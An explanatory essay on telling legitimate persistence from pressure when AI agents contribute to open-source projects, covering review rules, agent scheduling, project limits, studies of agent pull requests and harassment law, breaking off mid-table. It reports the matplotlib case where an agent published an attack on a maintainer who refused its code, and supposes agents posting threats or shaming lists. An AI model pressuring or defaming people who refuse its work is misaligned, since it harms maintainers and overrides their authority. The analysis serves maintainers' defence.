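# Telling legitimate persistence from escalating pressure in AI agents' contributions

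## How contributions are reviewed, and what changes when the contributor is an AI agent

Anyone may read, copy and modify the code of open-source software. People who have never met build it together, many of them unpaid volunteers. Anyone can propose a change, but only a project's maintainers, the people with authority over its code, can accept one. Since 2025, a growing share of proposals has come from AI agents, which are systems that take many steps, such as writing code, submitting it and answering comments, with little or no human approval of each one. Some agents keep pressing for their work to be accepted after a maintainer has ignored or refused it. Human contributors do this too, and they are often right to, because maintainers overlook good changes and sometimes misjudge them. A maintainer who gets a third message about the same change therefore has to work out whether it deserves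 an answer or is an attempt to pressure them.

### From issue to merge

Suppose a small library on the code-sharing site GitHub converts written dates into a standard format, but misreads dates in Portuguese. A user who notices this opens an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. A maintainer reads the issue and decides whether the project wants a fix. If so, they may add a label such as "good first issue" to invite newcomers.

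A contributor then copies the code, fixes it in the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Its page shows every line added or removed, with a description at the top and space for discussion below. In projects that work by mailing list, contributors email patches instead. By default, contributors don't need permission to do any of this.

The new pull request triggers automated checks. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical ones: a search for leftover to-do notes, a check for consistent formatting, and tests of whether the new code breaks existing features. Maintainers choose which checks to run. If one fails, the contributor usually has to revise the code. Even if they all pass, the checks can't establish whether the project wants the feature or who will maintain it in five years.

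So a person has to read the change. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) gathers earlier findings that reviewers mainly look for defects and trust contributors with a reputation, and that project owners judge newcomers by their visible activity. The reviewer may ask the contributor for revisions, sometimes over several rounds. Somebody with write access, meaning permission to alter the project's code, then either merges the change or refuses it by closing the pull request unmerged. The contributor can withdraw the proposal but cannot merge it.

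A pull request can also go unanswered, an outcome for which GitHub has no button. Decisions without explanation are common as well. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that only 7,408, about 22%, had drawn a comment from a human reviewer, although 31,284 had been merged or closed. These figures probably overstate how often outside contributors get no comment. For one of the five agents, OpenAI's Codex, the median time from opening to decision was about a minute, which looks much more like developers approving their own tool's output than maintainers weighing an outsider's proposal.

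### Why review time is scarce

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that creating a pull request has become easy, while reviewing one takes a person about as long as ever. Suppose the maintainer of the date library has five free hours a week and needs half an hour per review, which is enough time for ten reviews. If forty pull requests arrive, thirty have to wait, including any good ones among them. Every ping (a short message asking for attention to an unanswered contribution) takes a few minutes out of the same five hours.

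Treude and Baltes read 50 policies, announcements and essays from October 2025 to October 2026 about how agents are changing contribution. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was about review capacity. Maintainers wrote nine of the documents, and their emphasis was different. They complained in all nine that expectations between contributors and maintainers had become unsettled, and in seven that nobody was clearly responsible for a change. None of the nine listed the volume of contributions or the load on infrastructure as a complaint. In the commit that introduced its AI policy, the Ghostty terminal project blamed agents for removing the "natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. Writing a patch used to take an evening, which kept many careless patches from arriving.

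Often only one person reviews an agent's contribution. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study in which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who handled them. A single developer reviewed and fixed the agent's work in 78.9% of cases, and this was true of most pull requests even in the small projects with the heaviest agent use. A developer who does all the reviewing also has to handle all the follow-up.

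### How an agent runs

A language model on its own produces only text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that repeatedly gives it instructions and recent events, carries out the actions its output calls for, and feeds back the results. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes agents that edit several files, run the tests and submit the code for review with little human intervention. If the program has a GitHub account, the agent can also post comments.

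An agent's follow-up depends on scheduling. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, can start an agent at fixed times as well as when a message comes in. The standard setup in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* creates a "proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes. On each run, an agent with the right tools could look for replies and post again. The agent can also finish a run without messaging its owner.

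The agent's standing instructions are stored in ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that some of these files go into the model's input on every turn and contain instructions to read others, including the agent's daily logs and SOUL.md, which describes its character. According to the template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent starts each session fresh and relies on the files for continuity. If Monday's notes leave out a maintainer's refusal, the agent may therefore persist on Tuesday, asking again as though nobody had answered.

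An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can stop it. Operators differ greatly in how closely they watch their agents. The term covers both a developer who reads each change before it goes out and the anonymous person behind the matplotlib incident of February 2026, in which an agent published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, this operator had told the agent to schedule jobs to check for mentions on GitHub and find projects to work on. The agent had its own accounts, and the operator rotated between models from different companies so that no one company could see everything it did.

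### What the maintainer can see

The maintainer sees almost none of this machinery. They see text, when it arrived, and the account's history. In the matplotlib case, the clues were slight. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, points to code that was clearly AI-generated and a profile with a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji.

Each kind of evidence is weaker when the contributor may be an agent. Watanabe and colleagues, for example, counted courteous phrases such as "please" and "happy to" in pull request descriptions and found that their density varied by product and was high for the coding tool Cursor. A maintainer may learn from a polite message which tool wrote it, but nothing about what the sender will do after a refusal. Timing is ambiguous too, because comments at exact intervals suggest a scheduled job but could also come from a person who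 set reminders.

Account history is a more reliable signal. GitHub plans to exempt contributors from some limits based on account age or an earlier merged pull request. But a good record shows only that past work was acceptable, and an honest newcomer has no record. Many agents leave traces, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. *Agentic Much* (2026) used these traces to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Operators can leave these traces out, though, so their absence is weak evidence that no agent was involved.

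None of these things is intent. A maintainer can at least assume that a human contributor meant what they wrote, but an agent's operator may never have read the agent's message. The operator's intent may have been only one general line in an instruction file, written weeks earlier and not for any particular project.

### Volume and limits in 2026

According to GitHub's annual report for 2026, as summarised in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, agents started more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September, up from 17% in March. The September count was 110 million, about six times March's. That fits the March figure of 17 million on the page of the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer. In September, projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest.

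These totals include a great deal of work that agents do on their operators' own code, where they don't have to persuade a stranger to accept it. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) is more relevant. It looked at about a million repositories of critical open-source code and found agents as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. None of these sources counts unsolicited contributions separately, but the upward trend is clear enough.

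Platforms and projects have responded mostly with partial limits on outside contributions. In February 2026 GitHub added settings that let a project turn pull requests off or accept them only from people with write access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests users without write access may have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's cap, drafts do not, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues that month (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026), and in August it extended the cap to all the repositories of an organisation (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*,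 2026). Projects can set the cap loosely. For the mapping software GRASS, Choinière chose 20 from a permitted range of 1 to 1,000, to stop a single account from flooding the project without disturbing regular contributors (*GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

Treude and Baltes describe several projects that have gone further on their own. Ghostty automatically closes a pull request unless a maintainer has vouched for its author. The Ladybird web browser project takes code only from its maintainers. LLVM, a large compiler project, bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval. The Rust programming language project accepts model-written changes only if the contributor discloses them and has arranged them in advance, among other conditions. Its reviewers may close anything else "no questions asked".

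These rules all limit who may submit and how much. A cap on open pull requests doesn't limit comments, so an account with one open pull request can post about it every day without exceeding the cap. Vouching keeps out patient strangers as well as abusive ones, and it does nothing about a vouched contributor who becomes abusive after a refusal. Dealing with that requires someone to read the messages and judge them.

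### The problem of classification

When a contributor proposes a change, meets with silence or refusal, and follows up with more messages and actions, the maintainer must decide whether to answer these on their merits or treat them as pressure and stop them. The maintainer has to base this decision on what is visible (the messages, their timing, the account's history, and anything the contributor has published elsewhere). An answer on the merits may well be another refusal.

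Persistence here means continuing to seek acceptance after silence or refusal, by any means. Pressure is a kind of persistence that seeks acceptance by making refusal unpleasant or harmful for the person who decides, without showing that the contribution deserves it. Every follow-up takes some of the maintainer's time, so whether one is pressure depends on what it relies on to change the decision. A ping with a useful new test takes longer to read than a bare threat, but the test is new evidence about the code and gives the maintainer a reason to accept it. The threat only gives them a reason to stop refusing, such as the prospect of an unpleasant week.

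The wording of a single message often doesn't show whether it is legitimate persistence or escalating pressure. For example, a contributor to the date library might write, "Checking in on this one. Users are still hitting the bug, and I'd like to know what is holding it up."

In one thread, the maintainer asked for a test, the contributor added it the next day, and three weeks passed without a reply. The contributor's message is the first since then. Several users have indeed complained in the issue, and nobody has refused anything. The contributor is asking a fair question that the maintainer could answer with a review or a rough date.

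In another thread, the maintainer had closed the pull request and explained that the library would soon hand all non-English dates to a different package. The contributor asked for reconsideration, and the maintainer confirmed the decision. The contributor then announced a public list of maintainers who ignore their users, with this maintainer at the top. Two days later, the contributor posted the same message as in the previous example, word for word. The maintainer had already explained twice what was "holding it up", and the mention of users now recalled the list, so the message implied an offer to remove the maintainer's name if the pull request was accepted.

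Suppose agents wrote in both threads, each running a daily job with instructions to follow up on stalled contributions. The job could produce that sentence in either thread without the operator having read it, and in the second thread the agent's notes may no longer include the maintainer's explanation. It would then be hard to say that anyone meant the message as a threat, but the list would still be public and have the maintainer's name on it.

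## Follow-ups, resubmissions and appeals that projects expect

Many projects expect contributors to follow up. Maintainers of some of the largest have written down how long to wait, what a reminder should contain and whom to ask when a review stalls. These rules are a good baseline for ordinary persistence because the maintainers wrote them with no particular dispute in mind. But they come from projects with many reviewers. A library with one maintainer and five free hours a week probably has no such page, so its contributors have to guess.

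### Written rules on pings, resends and appeals

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, takes patches by email. Contributors usually wait two to three weeks for comments, according to the patch submission guide in the kernel's documentation. The kernel's networking developers set additional rules in the same documentation, under *Networking subsystem (netdev)*. LLVM and GCC, two projects that build compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions), publish comparable rules.

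| Rules | When to follow up | How to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, general guide | After at least a week, or longer during a merge window | Check that the patch went to the right place, then ping; after a couple of weeks, an unchanged patch may go out again with "RESEND" in the subject line |
| Kernel, networking code | When a thread has been idle for more than a week | Ask about the next step and offer a best guess at it, or post the next version |
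| LLVM | After a week, or every couple of days if the change is urgent | Post a comment with the word "Ping"; if it is urgent, give reasons |
| GCC | After about two weeks | Write to the same mailing list with a short summary and a link to the original message |

A merge window is the two weeks at the start of each kernel release cycle when the main maintainers send new features to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. During those two weeks, they have little time for anything else.

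The waiting times are conventions that change with the workload. The kernel guide used to put the wait for comments at about a week, until Brown (2023), in *[PATCH] docs* proposed the longer figure. Brown did not change the one-week minimum for pings, so a contributor can now follow the guide and still ping a week or two before a reply would normally arrive.

Projects also disagree about what a ping should look like. A comment that says only "Ping." is normal at LLVM but rude on the kernel's networking list. The networking developers keep a public queue that shows the status of every patch, so they are unlikely to have missed one that is still in it, and a bare ping gives them nothing to act on. GCC, by contrast, invites reminders because patches sometimes "fall through the cracks". A maintainer should therefore not read much into the tone of a newcomer's one-word ping, since the sender may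 have learned the habit in a project that teaches it.

Resubmission rules are mostly meant to spare reviewers from reading the same code twice. The kernel's "RESEND" rule, which Petkov wrote in 2021, covers only patches that haven't changed at all since the last posting. A revised patch gets a new version number and a list of changes. In GCC, the covering message should explain what changed and identify any unchanged patches in the series. On the networking list, contributors wait at least 24 hours between versions so that reviewers in every time zone can comment.

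Projects write less about appeals. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough*, a contributor who honestly believes that a decision is wrong may, after trying everything else, appeal to a "higher power", which in practice means the senior developer Andrew Morton. Morton may well agree with the original decision. On LLVM's mailing list, in *[RFC] High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*, a contributor who had several times pinged a patch weekly for a month or more without any reply asked what an author was supposed to do. The answer was to keep pinging, and to escalate by trying other reviewers or someone responsible for a broader area of the code. GCC's contribution page names nobody to appeal to.

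### One ping, four situations

Suppose the date library contributor from the previous section posts "Any news on this?" under their pull request. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the maintainer has already told them.

Most projects ask contributors to ping if nobody has answered. When a newcomer to the kernel asked whether silence meant that a patch had been rejected, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2022) replied that patches get lost and that the newcomer should wait a few weeks and post the patch again. Boessenkool (2019), in *Make clear, when contributions will be ignored*, wrote that GCC reviewers often forget a patch, or assume that its author no longer wants it, unless someone pings them every week. Pinging after silence thus shows the maintainer that somebody still cares about the change.

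If the maintainer has asked for changes, it is the contributor's turn to act. In the kernel's networking queue, the status "Changes requested" means that the reviewers expect a new version. A ping such as "Any news on this?" makes little sense at this point. Most likely the sender missed the comment or, if it is an agent, its notes left the comment out. The maintainer can just point to the request. The same ping is reasonable again once the contributor has posted the revision and another two weeks have passed without a reply.

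A refusal may also come with objections that the contributor could address. For example, the maintainer might have closed the pull request because the fix made the library slower for every language. A faster version, with timings, would be a proper resubmission. A ping alone would ignore the objection, and the maintainer would have to repeat it.

Finally, the maintainer may have refused the patch because of a policy, as in the earlier example where another package was to take over non-English dates. Revising the code can't resolve that objection. The contributor can ask the maintainer to reconsider the policy, but asking for news about the patch repeats a question the maintainer has already answered.

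Labels don't reliably show whether a refusal is final or leaves room for another attempt. On the kernel's networking list, "Rejected" means that the reviewers don't expect another version, while "Deferred" marks patches that should come back later. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a review process at Microsoft in which a contributor may update a rejected pull request and try again. GitHub shows only that somebody closed the pull request, so the contributor has to work out from the comments whether the refusal is final. Maintainers often soften a refusal out of kindness, and "I'm not convinced we need this" could be a final answer or an invitation to convince them. It is fair to send one follow-up asking which they meant. The networking developers provide a model for such messages, in which the contributor says who seems unhappy with what, proposes a remedy, and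 asks whether to go ahead.

### Conditions for legitimate persistence

These rules suggest five conditions. A legitimate follow-up answers what the maintainer said, adds something new, leaves time for a reply and goes through a channel the project provides. Once the decision is final, the contributor appeals or stops. None of these conditions can be applied mechanically, because a contributor can break any of them innocently or meet it and still be a nuisance.

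The Linux kernel documentation warns that "ignoring reviewers is a good way to get ignored in return", and code resubmitted without a response to the last round of comments will probably not be accepted. Contributors who disagree with a comment can explain that the reviewer has misread the code, or defend their own solution on technical grounds. LLVM also allows this, but the reviewers have to accept the contributor's reason.

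Sometimes a contributor cannot comply with every instruction. *Make claer, when contributions will be ignored* (Palauzov, 2018) describes a small build fix that Palauzov sent to the developers of GDB, a debugger that shares some files with GCC. They said to send it to GCC. After nearly six weeks and a reminder, GCC's developers said it should go to GDB first. Palauzov described the loop and asked how to get out of it, which was as good an answer as the situation allowed. An agent can easily fail in the opposite way, by writing a fluent, grateful reply to every comment and leaving the code as it was. A reply should count only if it comes with a code change or gives the reviewer a reason to leave the code alone.

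A follow-up can be legitimate without adding anything new. The Linux kernel's rules invite contributors to resend a patch unchanged, marked "RESEND". *When reviewers stop responding* is by a contributor who had complained about an ignored series of kernel patches. An experienced developer advised resending it, because things get lost. Six months and three resends later, there was still no response. The contributor was following that advice, and nobody had hinted that they should stop, but taken alone, the third resend looks like a refusal to take a hint.

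A resubmission needs new material only once somebody has answered. Before that, it needs at most an explanation, though even unanswered repetition can eventually become unreasonable. Kroah-Hartman's slides for a Linux Foundation (2012) event included the rule "Don't resend without saying why", and the "RESEND" label later let contributors say why in one word. After a refusal, the new material has to address the reason for it. If a maintainer objected to a patch's speed, an agent that renames the variables and rewords the description every night has not answered the objection, even though each version is new.

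**Leaving time.** The right interval depends on the project and the situation. LLVM accepts a ping every couple of days for an urgent change if the author explains the urgency. A fix for a crash that is hitting users today may well qualify. On the kernel's networking list, an author can also be too slow, because reviewers who wait weeks for the next version forget the details of the last one. Authors there should also wait until discussion of the old version has finished before posting a new one, even if the 24-hour wait has passed. Good spacing shows some consideration for the reader, but it is very weak evidence that the next message has a point. A scheduled job could post every seventh day for two years without breaking LLVM's one-week rule.

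**Using the proper channel.** A follow-up that seems considerate in one project may break another's customs. A private email to a maintainer can seem more tactful than a public reminder, but the networking maintainer has repeatedly asked people to write to the list instead. LLVM recommends asking for help on its Discord server. Contributors needn't keep using a channel where nobody answers. The LLVM contributor whose pings went unanswered for a month could have approached another reviewer without breaking the project's customs. A maintainer who sees someone repeat a request to a colleague should check whether the first request was answered before treating the second as an attempt to bypass the first reviewer. Appeals to people outside the project are different because those people have no authority to decide.

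**Stopping or appealing after a final answer.** In a large project, one person's refusal may not be final. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, nobody except perhaps Linus Torvalds has an absolute veto over code. Good work that one developer blocks needlessly tends to get in by another route. The date library has nobody else to appeal to, so an appeal goes back to the person who made the decision, and one well-argued request is about as much as that person can fairly be asked to read. If the answer is still no, the contributor can keep the fix in their own copy of the code.

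Even then, "final" has limits. Suppose a year later the replacement package turns out to misread Portuguese dates too. The maintainer's reason for refusing no longer fully holds. A contributor who brings this up is giving them information they didn't have when they decided, unlike an agent that reopens the question every month with the old arguments.

Breaking one of these conditions doesn't turn persistence into pressure. Most people who do it are careless, new or in a hurry, and a link to the project's rules will usually fix the problem. A message can also meet all five conditions and still be harmful. For example, a contributor could answer every comment, add a useful test, wait three weeks, write to the correct list, and end with a threat to make the maintainer's life difficult. The conditions describe how a follow-up helps someone reach a decision, so projects also need a ban on threatening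 or punishing maintainers who refuse.

One LLVM rule comes close to such a ban. Authors may not treat silence as approval or set a deadline for objections. A message like "I'll merge this on Friday unless someone objects" forces reviewers who would have said no to drop what they are doing and object by Friday, even though it is polite and may save everybody time. It makes approval harder to withhold without adding anything in favour of the change.

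### Automated reminders at Microsoft

Nudge, a program that Maddila and colleagues built, reminds developers about overdue pull requests after doing a fair amount of checking. Microsoft's experience with it was better than one might expect. A scheduled reminder, unlike a ping from a person, doesn't show that anyone has remembered the patch, so reviewers might find it useless or irritating.

Nudge predicts how long a pull request should take, using a statistical model and facts available when the author opens it. If the pull request takes longer than predicted, the program checks for activity such as new commits or review comments, and sends no reminder if it finds enough. Otherwise, it identifies who is blocking progress. This may be a reviewer who hasn't looked at the code, or the author, who hasn't dealt with the comments. The program reminds only that person, in a comment on the pull request.

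The researchers tested this in 147 Microsoft repositories over nine months. Nudge identified 12,356 overdue pull requests and sent reminders for 8,500 of them, chosen at random. (The paper gives this as 55%, but 8,500 is 69% of 12,356, so at least one of its figures is wrong.) Overdue pull requests that got a reminder had an average lifetime 60.62% shorter than those that didn't, and 81.53% of those that got one closed within a week. Developers could rate the reminders, and 73% of the ratings were positive.

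In 2021 Microsoft extended Nudge to 8,000 repositories, where it sent 210,000 reminders in a year. The results looked similar, with 83.65% of pull requests closing within a week and 71% of ratings positive, but this time there was no comparison group.

Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that automated reminders can speed up pull requests. It is weaker evidence about acceptance, because a pull request at Microsoft closes when the author abandons it as well as when it merges. Nudge also had two advantages that an agent lacks when it reminds a volunteer about the agent's own patch. Authors and reviewers worked for the same company, where reviewing was part of their jobs, and Nudge had no stake in any particular change and would remind an idle author as readily as an idle reviewer.

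GCC's developers had already had a similar argument in early 2019, when Palauzov, still waiting, suggested that the project's bug tracker send reminders every two weeks for patches that were ready. Segher Boessenkool, a GCC developer, called reminders necessary under the project's way of working at the time and had no objection to a friendly ping from somebody with an interest in the patch, but wrote that "automated pings are spam: unwanted bulk mail". Another developer, Joseph Myers, pointed out that patches go unanswered for different reasons. Some fall between two maintainers' areas. Others lack tests or an explanation and would take too long to review, and a reminder doesn't supply what is missing.

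The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the tracker would have sent mail on a fixed schedule, whoever was responsible for the delay, while Nudge sends a reminder only when a pull request is late, inactive and waiting for an identifiable person. Palauzov also complained that reminders reward whoever is most insistent, and suspected that their real purpose was to find out who truly wanted a patch. If so, automated reminders defeat that purpose. A person who writes every week is showing some commitment, but an agent will keep writing until someone switches off the job. If maintainers give priority to patches with recent pings, agents' patches will move to the front of the queue without any human effort.

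More machine messages don't guarantee faster decisions. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,532 agent pull requests with comments from automated reviewers. Pull requests with more bot comments tended to take longer to resolve, with a rank correlation of 0.19, and their comments were less relevant on average. The correlation is modest, and difficult changes may attract more comments. These bots were also reviewing code rather than sending reminders. Still, the result fits the view that Nudge worked because it was selective. An agent with a half-hourly check could likewise see whether anything has happened since its last message, work out whose turn it is, and post only if it is waiting on somebody else.

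### Agents that give up too early

An agent can also persist too little. If a reviewer spends half an hour explaining what is wrong with a patch and the agent never follows up, the bug remains and the reviewer's time is wasted. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) call this "ghosting" in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They counted a pull request as ghosted if the project had rejected it, a human had given feedback, and no new commit had followed for more than 14 days after that feedback.

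Ghosting was uncommon by this definition. The researchers found it in 3.8% of 2,364 agent pull requests with human feedback. Codex had the highest rate at 10.0%, followed by Anthropic's Claude at 3.1%, GitHub Copilot at 2.3% and Cognition's Devin at 0.9%. Moving the cut-off between 7 and 30 days made little difference. The paper's abstract says that agents "frequently" fail when they have to refine their work, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. There is also no human rate for comparison.

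The definition misses abandoned pull requests that are still open but have gone stale, which are probably common when a patch's author has vanished. It also counts an agent as ghosting when it stops for the right reason. If the date library's maintainer closes a pull request on policy, and the agent accepts this and makes no further commits, the agent has met the last of the five conditions and the study would record ghosting. A refusal often has little to do with the quality of the agent's work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

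Dao and colleagues also found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request if its description included a plan, and more likely to if they had submitted a large change across many files without one. When the researchers manually checked cases their prediction model had missed, they found small, safe-looking patches that stalled after a reviewer gave subjective feedback. A comment like "This feels like the wrong place for it" is harder to act on than a failing test, and a short question from the contributor would be welcome in response.

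Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests to see whether anyone had to fix them within 30 days. Confirmed fixes were rare, at 3.68% for agents' changes and 2.34% for humans' changes in the same repositories over the same period. The odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Of the 263 confirmed fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent, 27.4% from a human and the rest from a different agent. Copilot made 95% of the fixes to its own changes, while Codex made 59.2% of the fixes to its own.

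"The same agent" here means the same product, so a Codex fix to a Codex change could come from a different developer who also used Codex. In many cases, a person presumably noticed the bug and asked for the repair, so the figures don't show that agents look after their work unprompted. They also cover only merged changes, so they don't show who finishes abandoned ones. All of these pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier. Newer agents can keep at a task for much longer, so fewer should quit halfway and more should come back after a refusal.

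A maintainer who has asked for changes and heard nothing can ping the author before finishing the patch themselves or closing it. Nudge sent such pings when the author was causing the delay.

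## When repetition alone becomes unreasonable

Project rules on waiting and pinging mostly set the interval between reminders, not how many a contributor may send. Suppose an agent submits a correct, tested patch to the date library and then posts thirty follow-ups, one a day. Each is polite and true, such as "The tests still pass, and I'm happy to make any changes you'd like." A maintainer would struggle to object to any one of them, but by the end of the month most people would say something had gone wrong.

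Some people write to courts, regulators and complaint offices for years about a single grievance. These bodies have rarely judged such persistence unreasonable because of the number of messages alone. Repetition becomes unreasonable when the sender no longer has grounds to expect another message to achieve anything legitimate, or when the work it causes is out of proportion to what it could achieve.

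### Harassment as a course of conduct

In England, harassment is both a crime and a civil wrong under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. The Act forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment if the person pursuing it knows or ought to know that it does. A court therefore looks at the whole series of acts. Judges require more than unreasonable conduct, because the same conduct can lead to a criminal conviction. It must be persistent, deliberate and oppressive, and must cause someone alarm, fear or distress.

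In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered a letter-writing campaign that began with good grounds but later lost them. Michael Willoughby had worked for one of Timothy Hayes's software companies, and the two fell out in 2002. From late 2003, Willoughby accused Hayes of fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion in letters to the police, a government department and the Official Receiver, a public official who investigates insolvencies. He exchanged about 400 communications with the Official Receiver alone. None of the letters went to Hayes, but Willoughby knew that Hayes would hear of them.

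The Act excuses conduct pursued to prevent or detect crime, and Willoughby relied on this defence. The trial judge found that he had sincerely believed the accusations throughout and had reasonable grounds for suspicion at first. Willoughby had said that the companies' bank statements would settle the matter. By 14 June 2007 the Official Receiver had examined them and reported that they did not support him. Willoughby carried on, and when an authority refuted one allegation he moved to another.

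Both sides accepted that the defence covered the period up to June 2007, but the judges held by four to one that it did not cover what came after. Lord Sumption's leading judgment applied a test of rationality, which is easier to meet than reasonableness. A person meets it if they acted in good faith and thought about the evidence, so that there was some logical connection between the evidence and what they did, whether or not a reasonable person would have reached the same conclusion. Willoughby failed even this test after June 2007, because the authorities had refused to deal with him any further and another letter couldn't have helped to detect a crime even if Hayes had committed one.

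Lord Reed dissented. Parliament had written a requirement of reasonableness into other parts of the Act but not into this defence, and he doubted that a jury could tell unreasonable conduct from irrational conduct. He also worried that investigative journalists, who upset people by persisting, might now have to justify themselves in court. These are strong objections to reading an unwritten limit into a criminal statute, but they matter less to a maintainer who only has to decide whether to close a thread.

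The case is useful mainly because we can date the point at which repetition became unreasonable. From June 2007, Willoughby no longer had an excuse for his letters, whether or not they became ruder or more frequent, because he had received the answer he had said would settle the question. But the case doesn't show that harmless messages can become harassment through repetition alone, because the letters accused a man of crimes and Willoughby had also passed on confidential information about Hayes's health.

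### Vexatious requests for information

Freedom-of-information law is a closer comparison for the agent's thirty messages, because the individual requests are often harmless and the staff who have to answer them are the ones who suffer. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds, but the authority may refuse a "vexatious" request. The Act does not define "vexatious".

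The leading case is the Upper Tribunal's *Dransfield v Information Commissioner* (2012). In 2010 Mr Dransfield asked a council about a pedestrian bridge and its lightning protection. The council refused because of the volume and frequency of his earlier letters on similar subjects. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's decisions, thought this request benign and sided with Dransfield. The Upper Tribunal disagreed. Judge Wikeley adopted a definition of vexatious as a "manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use of a formal procedure" and proposed four matters to weigh:

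- the burden on the authority and its staff, including the number, breadth, pattern and duration of earlier requests
- the requester's motive
- the value or serious purpose of the request
- any harassment of staff, or distress to them.

Wikeley did not intend these as a checklist. Dransfield took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2015 and lost again, but Lady Justice Arden started by asking whether the request had a reasonable foundation, meaning some reason to think that the information would be of value to the requester or the public. Even a vengeful requester has such a foundation if they want important information that the authority ought to publish. Arden also said that the hurdle for finding a request vexatious is high, since the requester is exercising a constitutional right.

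According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Does the value and purpose of the request justify its impact?*, Dransfield had made 11 requests in five years, or about one every five or six months, along with a good deal of follow-up correspondence. The number was not enormous, but some of the earlier requests counted against him because they had led to abuse and unsupported allegations against staff.

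Two 2016 Upper Tribunal decisions also confirm that no fixed number of requests makes repetition unreasonable. In *AD v The Information Commissioner*, Dransfield had sent the Commissioner's own office 15 requests within 16 working days. The judge thought that probably only one was rude, but quoted Wikeley's remark that a "torrent of individually benign requests" may cause disruption. In *CP v The Information Commissioner*, four requests in two months were enough. Colin Parker had complained for years that a health research body had not reappointed him to a committee on which he volunteered. After the body told him that it would no longer answer his letters, he sent three more requests within eight weeks. Even so, the judge criticised the Commissioner for relying on a bare one-page chronology. An assessment has to consider what the earlier requests were about and whether the authority dealt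 with them properly.

The First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Steve Sanders v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) comes closest to a ruling on repetition alone. Sanders had complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between consumers and financial firms, about how an insurer responded to repeated sewage floods in his home. The service dismissed the complaint in February 2022 and told him several times that it would not reopen it. He sent 32 information requests that year and, by the service's count, between 800 and 900 emails by March 2023, many of them copied to about 200 staff. Sanders disputed the figures, but the tribunal accepted that he had overloaded the service's email queues.

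The tribunal also accepted that Sanders was sincere and had no improper motive, and it made allowance for the effects of autism on how he wrote. It still found against him, holding that the burden alone would have justified the refusal even if all his grievances were correct. If the service missed its deadlines, his remedy was to complain to the Commissioner, not to send more emails. The case is not quite an example of repetition alone, because some of the messages accused staff of corruption and the tribunal counted their tone as a supporting factor.

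This is hard to reconcile with Arden's protection for people who seek important information, and judges have resolved the conflict by weighing a request's value against its burden. Berridge and Proud (2018), in *Recent decisions of the Commissioner and Tribunal*, describe a case in which the historian Professor Ashton asked for 1,053 pages of Prime Minister's Office files on relations with Libya. The public interest was clear, but so was the burden of removing material that touched on national security. The Upper Tribunal held that a decision-maker must always balance the two, so a valuable request can still be too burdensome.

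### What complaint offices look for

Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies and some businesses, see more persistence than most courts do. The ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales has published advice on it since 1998. The advice was first titled "Dealing with Difficult Complainants", but the ombudsman later changed the wording to stress that staff should judge the conduct and avoid labelling the person. The most recent version is *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant* (2021).

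Under this approach, frequency alone can make conduct unreasonable. The NSW Ombudsman's *What is unreasonable conduct and why does it happen?* defines conduct as unreasonable if what someone does, or how often they do it, causes serious problems of safety, health, workload or fairness for anyone involved in handling complaints or affected by it. That includes other complainants, who wait longer while staff answer the same person again. *Managing Unreasonable Persistence*, from Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, lists signs such as excessive correspondence through several channels and refusal to accept a final decision after all appeals have run out. The NSW Ombudsman's *Strategies for managing unreasonable persistence* recommends responding with a firm and polite "no" that makes clear no amount of pressure will change the decision.

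In *Unusually persistent complainants*, Lester, Wilson and colleagues (2004) examined whether the people whom staff find unusually persistent differ from other complainants. They asked experienced staff at six Australian ombudsman offices to fill in questionnaires about closed cases. For each complainant staff considered unusually persistent, they also picked a control, the next person on the register of the same sex and similar age with a broadly similar complaint. The researchers received 52 questionnaires on persistent complainants and 44 on controls.

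| Feature | Persistent | Controls |
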